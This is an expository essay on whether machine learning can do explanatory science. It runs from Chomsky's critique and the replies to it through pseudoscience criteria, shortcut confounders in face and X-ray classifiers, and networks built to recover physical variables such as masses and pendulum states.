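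### Norvig's reply

In 2011, after Chomsky repeated his criticism at an MIT symposium, Norvig, then Google's director of research, reduced it to five complaints and replied to each.

| Chomsky's complaint, as Norvig states it | Norvig's answer |
|---|---|
| Engineering success is irrelevant to science. | It is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. |
| Modelling linguistic facts is butterfly collecting, and only underlying principles matter. | Science needs both, and scientists have always spent most of their effort on gathering facts. |
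| Statistical models are incomprehensible and give no insight. | Nobody can understand billions of numbers one by one, but researchers can learn from where a model succeeds and fails. |
| People do not choose words by consulting a table of probabilities. | This is fair to the simplest models only. A listener has to find the likeliest meaning of a noisy signal, which is a problem of probability. |
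| Statistical models provably cannot learn language, so it must be innate. | The theorem in question concerns a different task from the one children face. |

Norvig is most convincing where Chomsky had made a definite prediction. In 1957, Chomsky argued that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although English speakers had never encountered any part of either. He concluded that a statistical model could not tell them apart. Norvig trained a crude model on books published between 1800 and 1954, and it rated the grammatical sentence about 10,000 times as probable as the reversed one.

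His argument about physics is weaker. He calls Newton's law of gravity a "trained model" because physicists estimated the constant G from experiments with random errors. He suggests that Chomsky objects only to the number of adjustable quantities. A model that predicts each word in a 100,000-word vocabulary from the two before it needs 10¹⁵ probabilities, while Newton's law needs one constant. But the two also differ in how much the data determine. Cavendish's measurements fixed the value of G but could not have changed the law's inverse-square form, whereas the form of a large network's predictions depends heavily on its data. Hogg and Villar (2024) make the same distinction in *Position*. They define machine learning broadly but exclude fitting a few numbers in a rigid model whose form stays the same as more data arrive.

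Norvig also offers a puzzle about the justices of the US Supreme Court, who all shake hands with one another when they meet. If n justices attend, there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table can list the same numbers, from 0 for one justice and 1 for two up to 36 for nine. Norvig regards the formula and the table as the same theory because they agree on every case possible with nine justices. He admits that the formula would be more useful if Congress added a tenth justice, since it gives 45 and the table has no entry for ten. Chomsky complains that machine learning produces tables. Norvig's example does not settle whether a particular network, which must compress its data, has stored something more like the table or the formula.

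Chomsky had also said that the statisticians' notion of success was new in the history of science. Norvig looked through recent issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged that every item was more about accurate modelling than insight. He warned that he might be biased, and the sample is tiny. He also found some theoretical insight in every item, so they do not show that accurate modelling is enough on its own.

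### Pearl and curve fitting

Pearl joined the dispute in 2018, when he told Quanta Magazine that the impressive achievements of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, all "amount to just curve fitting". He meant that such systems work only with associations, the lowest level of his hierarchy. *The Nooscope manifested* sets his criticism beside a 2008 claim by Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*: "the data deluge makes the scientific method obsolete." Anderson thought that correlation was enough. Chomsky and colleagues named no enthusiast who held such a view, but Anderson had published it.

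Curve fitting describes how engineers train a network. It limits what the network can learn from observations alone, but not what it can learn from records of experiments or written reports of them. Pearl made this qualification himself in a 2023 interview with *Amstat News*, where he noted that the text used to train language models already contains the causal knowledge of the people who wrote it.

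### Replies to the 2023 essay

Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, answered the newspaper essay the day after it appeared, in the blog post *The False Promise of Chomskyism*. He gave ChatGPT the sentence about John being too stubborn to talk to, and it interpreted the sentence correctly. The essay had complained that such a system would learn falsehoods from false data, and Aaronson asked how it could be otherwise. He also thought that language models had illuminated at least one part of the human capacity for language, the part that predicts what comes next. His list of the essay's complaints omits the one about Newton's laws.

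The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi went further in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), arguing that language models are themselves scientific theories of language because they embody definite assumptions that researchers can compare by how well they predict. In reply, Kodner, Payne and Heinz wrote that prediction is not explanation.

The essay's easiest claim to test was that programs like ChatGPT learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small networks on about 100 million words of English and on altered versions of the same text. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, and others reversed part of it. In another, a marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural came four words after the verb, a kind of counting rule found in no known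 human language. The networks learned English most efficiently and the randomly shuffled text least efficiently. The gap was smaller for the counting rule, but the networks still learned the marker's position less well than when it directly followed the verb.

The linguist Tim Hunter objected that this last comparison misses Chomsky's point, which is that human grammar depends on how phrases nest inside one another, not on counting words. A marker that always comes directly after the verb also has a fixed position in the string of words, so a network could learn both versions without learning how phrases nest.

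Later experiments had conflicting results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 languages and found that a small network could usually distinguish each one from its impossible counterparts, but could not cleanly separate the real languages as a group from the impossible ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025), also using several languages, found that in most cases the network learned real and impossible languages equally easily. The claim that both are equally easy to learn is therefore false for random shuffling and unsettled for subtler changes. All these experiments used networks far smaller than the one behind ChatGPT.

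People can also learn impossible languages. In his interview with Katz, Chomsky describes experiments in which researchers taught people invented rules, such as making a sentence negative by changing its third word. They learned the rules, but apparently without using the usual language areas of the brain, so he thinks they were solving a puzzle. The claim about humans is therefore that they learn such rules differently, and comparing how fast networks learn does not test that.

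For physics, what a system rules out after learning matters more than what it could have learned. Newton's laws of motion allow a planet to follow a square orbit if suitable forces turn it at the corners. Only his law of gravity rules this out, and he argued for that law from observations. A network that could have learned square orbits from different footage is no worse in this respect than Newton's laws of motion, as long as training on footage of real planets leaves it unable to predict such orbits.

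### Whether science can do without explanations

Hogg and Villar, an astrophysicist and a mathematician who both use machine learning, agree with much of Chomsky's diagnosis. In machine learning, they write, "only the data exist", and a model is good if it predicts held-back data well. They note that an engineer may replace a 23-layer network with a 42-layer one without any analysis, and that nobody minds that very different weights can give the same predictions. Physicists, by contrast, count forces, energies and wave functions among the things that exist. Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason's finding that the universe is expanding mattered because it revealed something about the history of the universe, though it also let astronomers predict the redshifts of new galaxies.

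Their comparison of Ptolemy with Kepler is less secure. They write that the two predicted the planets equally well, and that astronomers preferred Kepler because his ellipses fitted other new ideas. But older tables could misplace Mars by several degrees, and Kepler's tables of 1627 reduced such errors to a small fraction of a degree. Accuracy therefore counted in his favour, though it does not explain why anyone should care about ellipses.

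Hogg and Villar recommend machine learning for the parts of a project that nobody needs to understand. For example, cosmologists who study the faint radiation left over from the early universe have to subtract the glow of the Milky Way, and a network can model that glow without explaining it. A flexible model can also strengthen a causal claim. If a model that allows for many possible effects of dust or a faulty instrument still cannot account for what researchers observe, they have better reason to credit the cause they had in mind.

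They also identify uses that damage science. Suppose a network estimates the ages of stars, with a random error of about one billion years for each star and a constant bias of 0.1 billion years. For a single star, the bias hardly matters. Averaging 10,000 stars reduces the random error to 0.01 billion years but doesn't reduce the bias, which is then ten times the apparent uncertainty. Replacing a computationally demanding simulation with a network creates another danger. Researchers will repeat the full simulation if the network leads to a surprising result, but not if it leads to the expected one, so errors that agree with expectation go uncorrected.

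The philosopher Mel Andrews rejects the assumption, shared by many enthusiasts and critics, that machine learning works without theory. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews 2025) uses "theory" to mean any prior commitment about the thing under study. The no-free-lunch theorems support Andrews's view. Suppose a program has seen a lamp on for three nights and must guess the fourth. If every possible sequence of nights is equally likely, the lamp is on for the fourth night in half the sequences that begin this way, so every rule for guessing is right half the time. To do better, the program needs some assumption about how the nights are related.

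Andrews compares two uses of machine learning in biology. The first is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded with the help of much theory. Its designers gave it evolutionary comparisons between related proteins, because parts of a protein that change together across species are often in contact. They also penalised physically implausible bonds during training. In the second, biologists reduce measurements of thousands of genes to a two-dimensional plot and look for clusters, a method that some promote as free of human bias. When Tara Chari and Lior Pachter applied it to a known shape, the plot obscured the shape and introduced groupings that were not there.

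Weather forecasting, which Chomsky had used as an example in 2012, illustrates both sides. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing daily forecasts from a neural network, and on some measures they were up to 20 per cent more accurate than those of its physics-based model. But much of the network's training data came from an archive that meteorologists had built by combining observations with a physics-based model. This supports Andrews's argument that theory is needed, but the network's forecasts are still not explanations, because the theory used to produce the data need not be recoverable from the network in a form that anyone can use.

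Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, defends prediction without explanation most directly. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), he recommends "phenomenological models", which may explain nothing but predict accurately and much faster than a calculation from first principles. He thinks science needs them because some collective behaviour is hard to reduce to a few equations. For example, physicists know the laws that govern electrons but struggle to explain why two stacked sheets of carbon become a superconductor when one is rotated 1.1 degrees relative to the other.

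LeCun is closer to Chomsky than this suggests. He considers it hopeless to predict a video pixel by pixel, and he thinks science is largely a matter of finding a description that leaves out the unpredictable details. The backward loops of the planets, for example, became easy to understand once astronomers described the Earth as another planet circling the Sun. He also distinguishes models that predict what will happen from causal models that predict the result of an action. He and Chomsky disagree about whether a model that only predicts what will happen can by itself be a contribution to science.

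Premise 4 first claims that prediction without explanation cannot be science. Kepler's laws, the chemistry of Chomsky's childhood and modern weather forecasts all count against this, unless "science" means only finished theories. A more defensible claim is that a science that never got beyond prediction would be incomplete. Hogg and Villar could accept that, as could Chomsky's critic Liberman.

### Three tests for a network that predicts orbits

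The rest of premise 4 concerns the word "pseudoscience". Philosophers have proposed several criteria for pseudoscience, which we can apply to a network that has learned from photographs to predict the positions of Jupiter's moons accurately.

Karl Popper required a scientific theory to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Seen from Earth, Callisto moves back and forth across about 1,200 seconds of arc. If the network predicts its position to within one second of arc, a random guess would do as well only about once in 600 tries, and observations from one clear night could prove the network wrong. The network meets Popper's requirement more easily than many respected theories in the social sciences.

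The network is testable by Popper's standards, but it would not have satisfied him. He distinguished theories, which can be refuted, from instruments for calculation, which people merely stop using where they work badly. If engineers retrain the network after every failure and never count a failure as evidence against anything, they are using an instrument. Popper also preferred theories that rule out more. The network's forecasts rule out certain photographs of Jupiter, whereas Newton's theory also rules out certain tides, pendulum swings and comet paths.

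Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had been Popper's colleague, judged whole research programmes. In his view, a programme makes progress if it predicts novel facts and some of those predictions turn out to be true. It degenerates if its supporters only adjust it to fit what others have already found. One of his examples was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return in 1758, which it did.

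If "novel" means a new kind of fact, a network that only extends a series of photographs predicts no novel facts. It might even hide them. A flexible network trained on the observed positions of Uranus could have fitted the discrepancy that led Le Verrier to Neptune, leaving nobody a reason to look for another planet. But Elie Zahar, a student of Lakatos, proposed that a fact is novel if nobody used it to construct the theory, and Lakatos adopted the proposal. By that standard, Mercury's orbit could count as a novel fact in favour of general relativity although astronomers had known about it for decades. Every photograph that the engineers held back is also a novel fact, and the network predicts thousands of them.

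Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on pseudoscience, defines a claim as pseudoscientific if it concerns a matter within the domain of science, is so unreliable that nobody can trust it, and belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents present it as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. An accurate forecast of Callisto's position meets the first condition but not the second, so it is not pseudoscientific, however it is promoted. If the network's makers tested only its forecasts but announced that it had discovered the law of gravity, that claim might well be unreliable, and the definition could apply to it.

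The network therefore fails only the stricter version of Lakatos's test, because it does not lead to anything new. "Not yet an explanation" describes this failure better than "pseudoscience", since an explanation is what is missing and someone might still supply one by examining the network. Chomsky and colleagues would have a stronger case if they applied "pseudoscience" to Anderson's claim that scientists no longer need their methods.

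### Faces and knees

Other uses of machine learning come much closer to meeting Hansson's definition. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) examines networks that supposedly infer character from faces, as physiognomists have tried to do since ancient times. In the best-known case, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used photographs from social media to train a classifier to tell gay people from straight people. It was right 81 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women. In an early version of their paper, they wrote that the results gave "strong support" to the theory that hormones in the womb cause both homosexuality and atypical facial features. In the published version, they wrote only that the results were consistent with that theory.

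Other researchers found simpler explanations for the scores. Gay and straight people in the photographs differed in how often they wore glasses, make-up or facial hair, and above all in the angle of their heads to the camera. A lower camera makes a jaw look wider, regardless of the person's hormones. These differences are confounders, factors that vary with the label and so let a classifier succeed without detecting what its makers intended.

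Kosinski and colleagues tried to remove such confounders in a 2024 study of political views by telling students how to hold their heads. The correlation between predicted and actual views was 0.22, so the predictions accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation. Andrews and colleagues point out that the most informative parts of the face were the eyebrows, nostrils, outer lip and edge of the jaw, whose apparent proportions change most when a person tilts the head forward. They recommend a bite bar, which holds the jaw still, but add that even this would not justify an inference to biology.

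Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that their classifier identified convicted criminals with 89.5 per cent accuracy in a set of fewer than 2,000 identity photographs. In the few examples they published, the criminals wore dark T-shirts and looked glum, while the others wore white collars and smiled. The accuracy figure would also be a poor guide to the classifier's usefulness on the public. Suppose one person in a hundred has a conviction and the classifier is equally accurate for everyone. Among 10,000 people, it would correctly flag about 90 of the 100 with convictions but wrongly flag about 1,040 of the other 9,900, so only about one in twelve of those flagged would have a conviction.

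Andrews and colleagues accept that accurate predictions reflect real patterns, as defenders may argue, but dispute what those patterns mean. They also raise a difficulty for critics, which is that Newton could not experiment on the solar system either. They answer it with an observation by Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist, that astronomers could predict an eclipse years ahead although nobody could predict the weather two days ahead. The solar system has few important causes, while a human life has many. The solar system is chaotic too, but only over millions of years. Lichtenberg also jokingly proposed an intervention. If a flat nose really meant that a man enjoys other people's misfortunes, pressing his nose flat would make him start to enjoy them.

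Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, deliberately produced an absurd result of the same kind. They trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the scores as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Each score is the probability that the network ranks a random person with the habit above a random person without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

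Suppose, for example, that half the X-rays come from a city where 70 per cent of patients eat beans, and half from a city where 40 per cent do. The hospitals in the two cities use different machines, which leave slightly different traces in the image. A network that recognises only the machine will score 0.65 at predicting who eats beans. The researchers identified the make of the machine and the location of the clinic as likely confounders. Dartmouth Health reports that when the researchers tried to remove these, the networks mostly used other hidden patterns instead. The same networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers noted that this shows a network can detect such things, but not that it relied on them to predict beer drinking.

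Confounders can also mislead doctors. According to *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting such shortcuts, networks have identified collapsed lungs by the chest drain in the image. Doctors insert the drain as a treatment, so a network that depends on it will miss untreated patients.

The knee networks are not pseudoscience, because their makers wrote that the models "are not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer". Wang and Kosinski's network scored higher than the bean network, but they drew a conclusion about biology that their method could not support. In Hansson's terms, the cases differ in what the researchers asserted.

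A network that predicts orbits could have the same flaw as the networks trained on images of knees. Dust builds up on a camera's lens, and a network might learn to estimate the date from the dust and output the positions Jupiter's moons had around that date. It would still do well on photographs that the engineers had held back at random from the same years. Astronomers could expose the flaw by cleaning the lens, which would change the network's predictions but not the moons' positions.

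## Neural networks designed to find physical variables, 2018 to 2025

A network's forecasts alone don't show whether it relies on Jupiter's moons or on the dust on the lens. Researchers can make this easier to check by designing the network to pass everything it relies on through a few numbers that people can read. Between 2018 and 2025, several groups built such networks and compared those numbers with the quantities physicists use.

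In the late 1970s, Pat Langley's program BACON, which Herbert Simon helped to develop, had already rediscovered Kepler's third law from a table of distances and periods. An automatic search for a short formula that fits given numbers is now called symbolic regression. It can start only after somebody has decided which variables to put in the table, and the newer networks were an attempt to automate that decision.

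### A narrow middle layer

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) presents a network called SciNet. Its first half, the encoder, turns a set of observations into a few numbers, which form the middle layer. Its second half, the decoder, receives those numbers and a question, and outputs an answer. Because the decoder never receives the observations themselves, the middle layer has to contain all the information about them that the decoder needs.

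In one test, SciNet was given 50 positions of a simulated damped pendulum over five seconds and had to predict its position at some other moment. The middle layer had room for three numbers. Between examples, the researchers varied the friction and the strength of the restoring force, which pulls the pendulum back. After training, SciNet's typical error was less than 2 per cent of the size of the first swing. One of the three numbers followed the friction almost exactly, and another followed the restoring force. The third hardly changed, because training penalised the network for storing more than it needed.

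The pendulum's mass did not appear in the middle layer. The researchers had kept it fixed, but varying it would not have made it identifiable from such data, because the motion depends only on the ratios of the friction and the restoring force to the mass. More generally, a quantity needs a place in the middle layer only if it varies between examples and affects the answers.

The number of variables a network needs to store is also informative. When Iten and colleagues trained SciNet on simulated measurements of a quantum bit, the error dropped as they widened the middle layer to two variables. For a pair of quantum bits, it dropped until they reached six. Quantum theory gives the same counts, though SciNet was not given any quantum theory. In principle, one number could encode several variables. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.1234 and 0.5678 gives 0.15263748. The count is therefore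 meaningful only if the decoder is smooth, so that it can't separate the digits again.

### The Sun and Mars from the Earth

SciNet became known for an example that used two angles, the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth. Iten and colleagues simulated 3,665 weekly observations of these angles within Copernicus's lifetime, assuming that the Earth and Mars move round the Sun in circles at constant speed. Given the angles in one week, SciNet had to predict them for up to 50 weeks.

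Here the middle layer held two numbers, as many as the input, so it compressed nothing. A different restriction shaped what the network stored. To move forward a week, it could only add a constant to each stored number. Measured from the Sun, the direction of Mars advances by a constant 3.67 degrees a week and that of the Earth by 6.90 degrees, whereas Mars's direction from the Earth changes unevenly and sometimes goes backwards. After training, the two stored numbers were linear combinations of the two angles measured from the Sun. The typical error was below 0.4 per cent of a full circle, or about 1.4 degrees.

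Iten and colleagues concluded that SciNet had switched to a Sun-centred description, as Copernicus did. The geometry supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose Mars is at angle φ on a circle of radius r round the Sun, and the Earth is at angle ψ on a circle of radius s. In the notation used earlier for epicycles, the arrow from the Earth to Mars is

r e^(iφ) − s e^(iψ).

This is the sum of two steady circular motions, which is what Ptolemy used. He would have read φ as the position of the epicycle's centre on the deferent, and ψ, shifted by half a turn, as Mars's position on the epicycle. SciNet found two steadily turning angles that the Sun-centred and Earth-centred systems share, and its data could not distinguish between the two systems.

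### Marcus and Davis's criticism

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis made a related objection in Nautilus' *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (2019), after journalists had reported that AI was teaching itself the laws of physics. They called SciNet "a calculator, not a discoverer" and pointed out that nothing in it marks its two numbers as angles measured from the Sun. The numbers could equally be masses that change with time, or electric charges. People supplied the interpretation and had also selected the two relevant angles beforehand.

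They also objected that the simulated sky was much simpler than the real one. Mars's orbit tilts 1.8 degrees from the Earth's, so the planet moves north and south within a strip about four degrees wide. Ptolemy's measurements were mostly accurate to a tenth of a degree, so he and Copernicus had to account for this movement, but SciNet did not have to. Real planets also speed up and slow down. Seen from the Sun, Mars can be nearly 11 degrees ahead of or behind where it would be if it moved at a constant speed, so in real data its angle would not advance by the same amount each week.

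Iten and colleagues had already given a partial answer. They used simulations because experiments have thoroughly tested the theories involved, and they did not think this limited SciNet to the theory behind the simulation. They hoped to find a different formulation that makes the same predictions, especially for quantum mechanics. They also acknowledged that what makes a representation good is "a choice we have to make", not a property of the physical system. This is a reasonable defence of simulated data, but it does not answer the complaint about ready-made variables.

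### Counting the variables in a video

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to get from raw video of a double pendulum to the variables that describe its motion, without telling the program anything about pendulums. Each video frame has 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers. A double pendulum, in which one rigid arm hangs from the end of another, needs only four: the angle of each arm and how fast each angle is changing.

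Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict the next two frames of a video from the previous two. They kept its middle layer wide, because when they narrowed it, the predictions broke down well before the layer reached the true number of variables. To find that number, they measured the dimension of the shape that the layer's values form over the whole video. If the values lie along a line, doubling the distance from a typical point doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a surface the number quadruples, and in four dimensions it is multiplied by 16. They then trained another network to compress the wide layer into exactly as many numbers as the shape has dimensions.

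For the double pendulum, the program returned 4.7 variables, according to Columbia Engineering (2022), the researchers' own faculty. Chen and colleagues rounded such results to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs, and got the correct answer, four. The rounding relied on a small piece of physics that they supplied themselves.

In *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024) later reran the method with a middle layer of 64 numbers and compared it with their own revised version. Hod Lipson worked on both projects.

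| System | True count | Chen and colleagues, rounded | Same method, rerun | Revised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Double pendulum with elastic arms | 6 | 6 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Inflatable dancing figure | unknown | 8 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 8 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Fire | unknown | 24 | 10.39 | 8.01 |

The revised method is very accurate on systems where the answer is known. The original variable counts for the dancing figure, the lava lamp and the fire seem much less reliable, because the same method with different settings gave about half as many or fewer.

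### Why the variables had no names

A correct count of the variables does not identify them. Columbia Engineering reports that two of the four variables for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, and found no good match. Boyuan Chen said of the program, "we don't yet understand the mathematical language it is speaking."

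Part of the difficulty is that no set of variables is uniquely correct. If four numbers determine the state of a pendulum, so do any four independent mixtures of them. The program found different variables each time the researchers restarted it, as expected from the earlier result about nonlinear mixing, because the training did not favour any one set.

The four variables encoded the familiar quantities only approximately. Chen and colleagues trained a probe, a small model that estimates a chosen quantity from a network's internal numbers. From the four variables, it recovered the angles of the arms to within about 10 degrees and their rates of turning to within about 90 to 130 degrees per second. Probes can only test for quantities that somebody has already thought of.

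The variables also behaved unlike any that a physicist would choose. A pendulum's angle changes smoothly, whereas the network's variables jumped abruptly between one frame and the next. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), which works with smoother variables, describes what the original method produced as a "highly disorganized state space". Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for sudden changes and trained the network to predict its own variables as well as the pixels. Symbolic regression could then translate the variables into formulas. For a single pendulum at angle θ, one of them was

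z = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26.

No textbook would use this quantity, but anyone can calculate it from the angle. Zhang and colleagues added an inductive bias towards smoothness, because the variables people find useful tend to be smooth. For the double pendulum, this reduced the mean squared mismatch between the network's variables and the best formulas for them from 0.26 to 0.007.

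### A mass for every body

The videos of the double pendulum all show the same pendulum, so its masses never vary, and the method of Chen and colleagues does not count them as variables. Likewise, Jupiter's mass is the same in every photograph of the night sky, so a network could spread its effects over thousands of weights without storing the mass as a number.

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) avoided this by giving each body its own number. They used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kilograms. The data cover 1980 to 2013 at half-hour intervals. They trained on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and kept the last three for testing.

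Their program is a graph network, which treats the 31 bodies as points and joins every pair with a line, making 465 lines. For each line, the same neural network takes the separation of the two bodies and the number attached to each, and outputs three numbers that are used as the components of a force. The program adds up the forces on a body and divides the sum by that body's number to get its acceleration. Training adjusts the bodies' numbers and the network's weights until the accelerations match the data, with the Sun's number fixed at 1 because only ratios matter.

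The designers supplied a good deal of mechanics:

- Newton's second law, because acceleration is force divided by the body's number;
- Newton's third law, because the program calculates one force for each pair and gives the other body its exact opposite;
- forces that act between pairs, follow the same rule for every pair and do not depend on where in space the pair is;
- a constant number for each body, which has to serve both as its resistance to acceleration and as its part in gravity;
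- indifference to direction, which they encouraged by rotating the whole solar system at random during training.

The third law matters most for mass, and Mach's definition relied on it too. Using one number for both inertial and gravitational mass also assumes that the two are equal, which Newton tested with his wooden boxes.

Lemos and colleagues did not supply the masses, the gravitational constant or the way the force depends on distance. After training, the learned masses differed from the true ones by 9.1 per cent on average. The researchers then applied symbolic regression to the shared network, using 500 examples of its inputs and outputs and allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The search tried more than a hundred million formulas and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its added complexity. The highest-scoring formula was Newton's law of gravity.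 When the researchers replaced the neural network with this formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6 per cent.

The errors were largest for bodies that hardly disturb any others. These included Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, and Mars, whose moons were too small for the data set. The errors were also large for three minor moons, Phoebe, Hyperion and Nereid. Astronomers had faced the same problem when they tried to weigh planets without moons, because a body's own mass cancels out of the equations for its path.

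The formula also predicted better than the network it came from. The network's forecast orbits drifted noticeably after several months as small errors built up, but the formula with the refitted masses was as accurate over the three test years as Newton's law with the true masses. A formula can also be used to calculate the effects of interventions, such as how Jupiter's moons would move if its mass were quadrupled, which is the test that Woodward's account requires. Lemos and colleagues expect the formula to hold at any scale, but expect the network to work only for inputs like those it was trained on.

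Premise 1 is therefore false as a claim about every machine-learning system, since this one ended up with a causal model of the solar system. But its designers had decided in advance that the bodies act on one another and how, and the system learned the strengths and the exact form of the law. The data also depended on physics, because they came from HORIZONS, a NASA service whose astronomers calculate positions by fitting a gravitational model, including masses, to observations. Marcus and Davis's complaint about prepared data thus applies in part to this experiment too, although the orbits are real, with all their tilts and changes of speed.

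Lemos and colleagues state their assumptions openly, and reply that there is "no way to 'discover' new theories" without some. Newton is a fair comparison, because he also applied laws of motion from elsewhere to the sky, though he first had to establish those laws.

### Concepts built up from experiments

In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave a program developed at Peking University 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, including some with balls that attract one another like planets. The program receives positions, spring lengths and times, with random measurement errors, and has to construct any other concept it uses. It mostly manipulates symbols, and its one small neural network only helps to choose which concepts to try together.

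The program starts with simple combinations, such as velocity, the change in a ball's position divided by the change in time. If a quantity stays constant in an experiment, the program stores it as a new concept and tries it in other experiments. It can define a ball's mass by hanging the ball from a standard spring and recording how far the spring stretches. In other runs, it defined mass by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. Physicists call the first gravitational mass and the second inertial mass. AI-Newton can establish that the two agree, and then keeps only one. Their agreement was almost inevitable, because the simulation's Newtonian equations use a single mass for each ball.

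AI-Newton extends its laws when they fail. For example, it finds that kinetic energy is the same before and after balls collide elastically. This is no longer true when a spring is attached, so the program looks for a simple extra term that makes the total constant again, and finds the energy stored in the spring. It adds gravitational potential energy, both near the ground and between planets, in a similar way. In up to 1,200 attempts, it found on average about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including the conservation of energy and Newton's second law.

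The paper's title describes the system as working "without prior physical knowledge", and it was indeed given no concepts of mass, energy or force. But Fang and colleagues told the program which things are balls and which are springs, and allowed it arithmetic and rates of change, which are the operations that Newtonian mechanics needs. They also provided a template for properties that belong to an object and that a standard experiment can measure. Most importantly, they designed the experiments, many of which isolate a single effect. Chomsky's falling leaves are hard to learn from because nobody has isolated the effects in that way. AI-Newton's definition of mass is close to Mach's, and both depend on someone bringing the right objects together. Its success is therefore evidence about learning from interventions, but not much evidence about what a program could learn by only watching.

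### Language models as experimenters

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, observe that AI has gone through the history of physics in reverse. Its early milestones were explicit equations, while its best-known recent successes, such as AlphaFold and the weather program GraphCast, predict accurately but offer no clear theory. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, think that researchers cannot rely on extracting an explanation from such a predictor after training, partly because general-purpose networks have predicted orbits without learning Newton's mechanics. They want training to favour mechanisms that a program can reuse across problems. The smoother variables of Zhang and colleagues are a modest example of how favouring certain solutions during training can help.

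Other researchers let language models do the experiments. These models need no special design to use the concept of mass, because their training text describes it, so a test of discovery has to change the laws of physics. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 simulated worlds built for this purpose. In some, gravity weakens unusually fast with distance or reverses at intervals, and others contain particles hidden from the model. The model chooses the starting positions and speeds of test particles, receives their paths with 5 per cent noise, and can fit a proposed law to the results. After a limited number of rounds, it submits a law as a computer program and an explanation in words.

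To pass, a model had to predict new paths accurately and score at least 90 per cent for its explanation, which another language model graded against an expert's marking scheme. Of the eleven models that Wiemann and colleagues tested in the first half of 2026, the strongest passed in about half the worlds. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and it gained less from extra rounds of experiments. The strongest models consistently failed in worlds with hidden particles or extra dimensions, where they had to infer something unseen, as Le Verrier did with Neptune.

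## Hidden states in networks trained to predict games and text, 2022 to 2026

The designers of the programs that recovered friction from pendulums and masses from orbits built in a narrow middle layer or the rule that bodies pull on one another in pairs. The networks behind chatbots have no such built-in structure. Engineers train a transformer to predict the next item in a sequence, and any representation it forms of the sequence's source arises only because it lowers the loss. Chomsky and colleagues had networks like these in mind when they wrote that machine learning posits no causal mechanisms, premise 1 of their argument.

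### The argument from compression

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave a well-known argument for the opposite view in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from March 2023. He said, "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) He granted that this is statistics, but thought that a program can compress the statistics of human writing only by working out what in the world produces them, including people's thoughts and feelings. In a conversation with the head of Nvidia that month, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that such a network learns "a world model", meaning an internal representation of whatever produces the data and of how it changes.

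The argument relies on the link between prediction and compression. Suppose a file lists Callisto's position every minute for ten years, more than five million entries in all. A one-page program containing Newton's law, a few masses, and the starting positions and velocities can regenerate the list to within measurement error. If working out the masses is the best way to compress the file, a network trained hard enough to compress it should end up representing them.

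The training loss includes the bits needed to encode the data but not the size of the network, so learning a long list of special cases does not increase the loss as long as the weights can hold it. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress photographs and recorded speech. It shrank pieces of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for the standard format PNG, and speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for FLAC. These figures exclude the size of Chinchilla's 70 billion weights. A model trained on text can hardly have learned how light reaches a camera, so it presumably used regularities within each file, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels.

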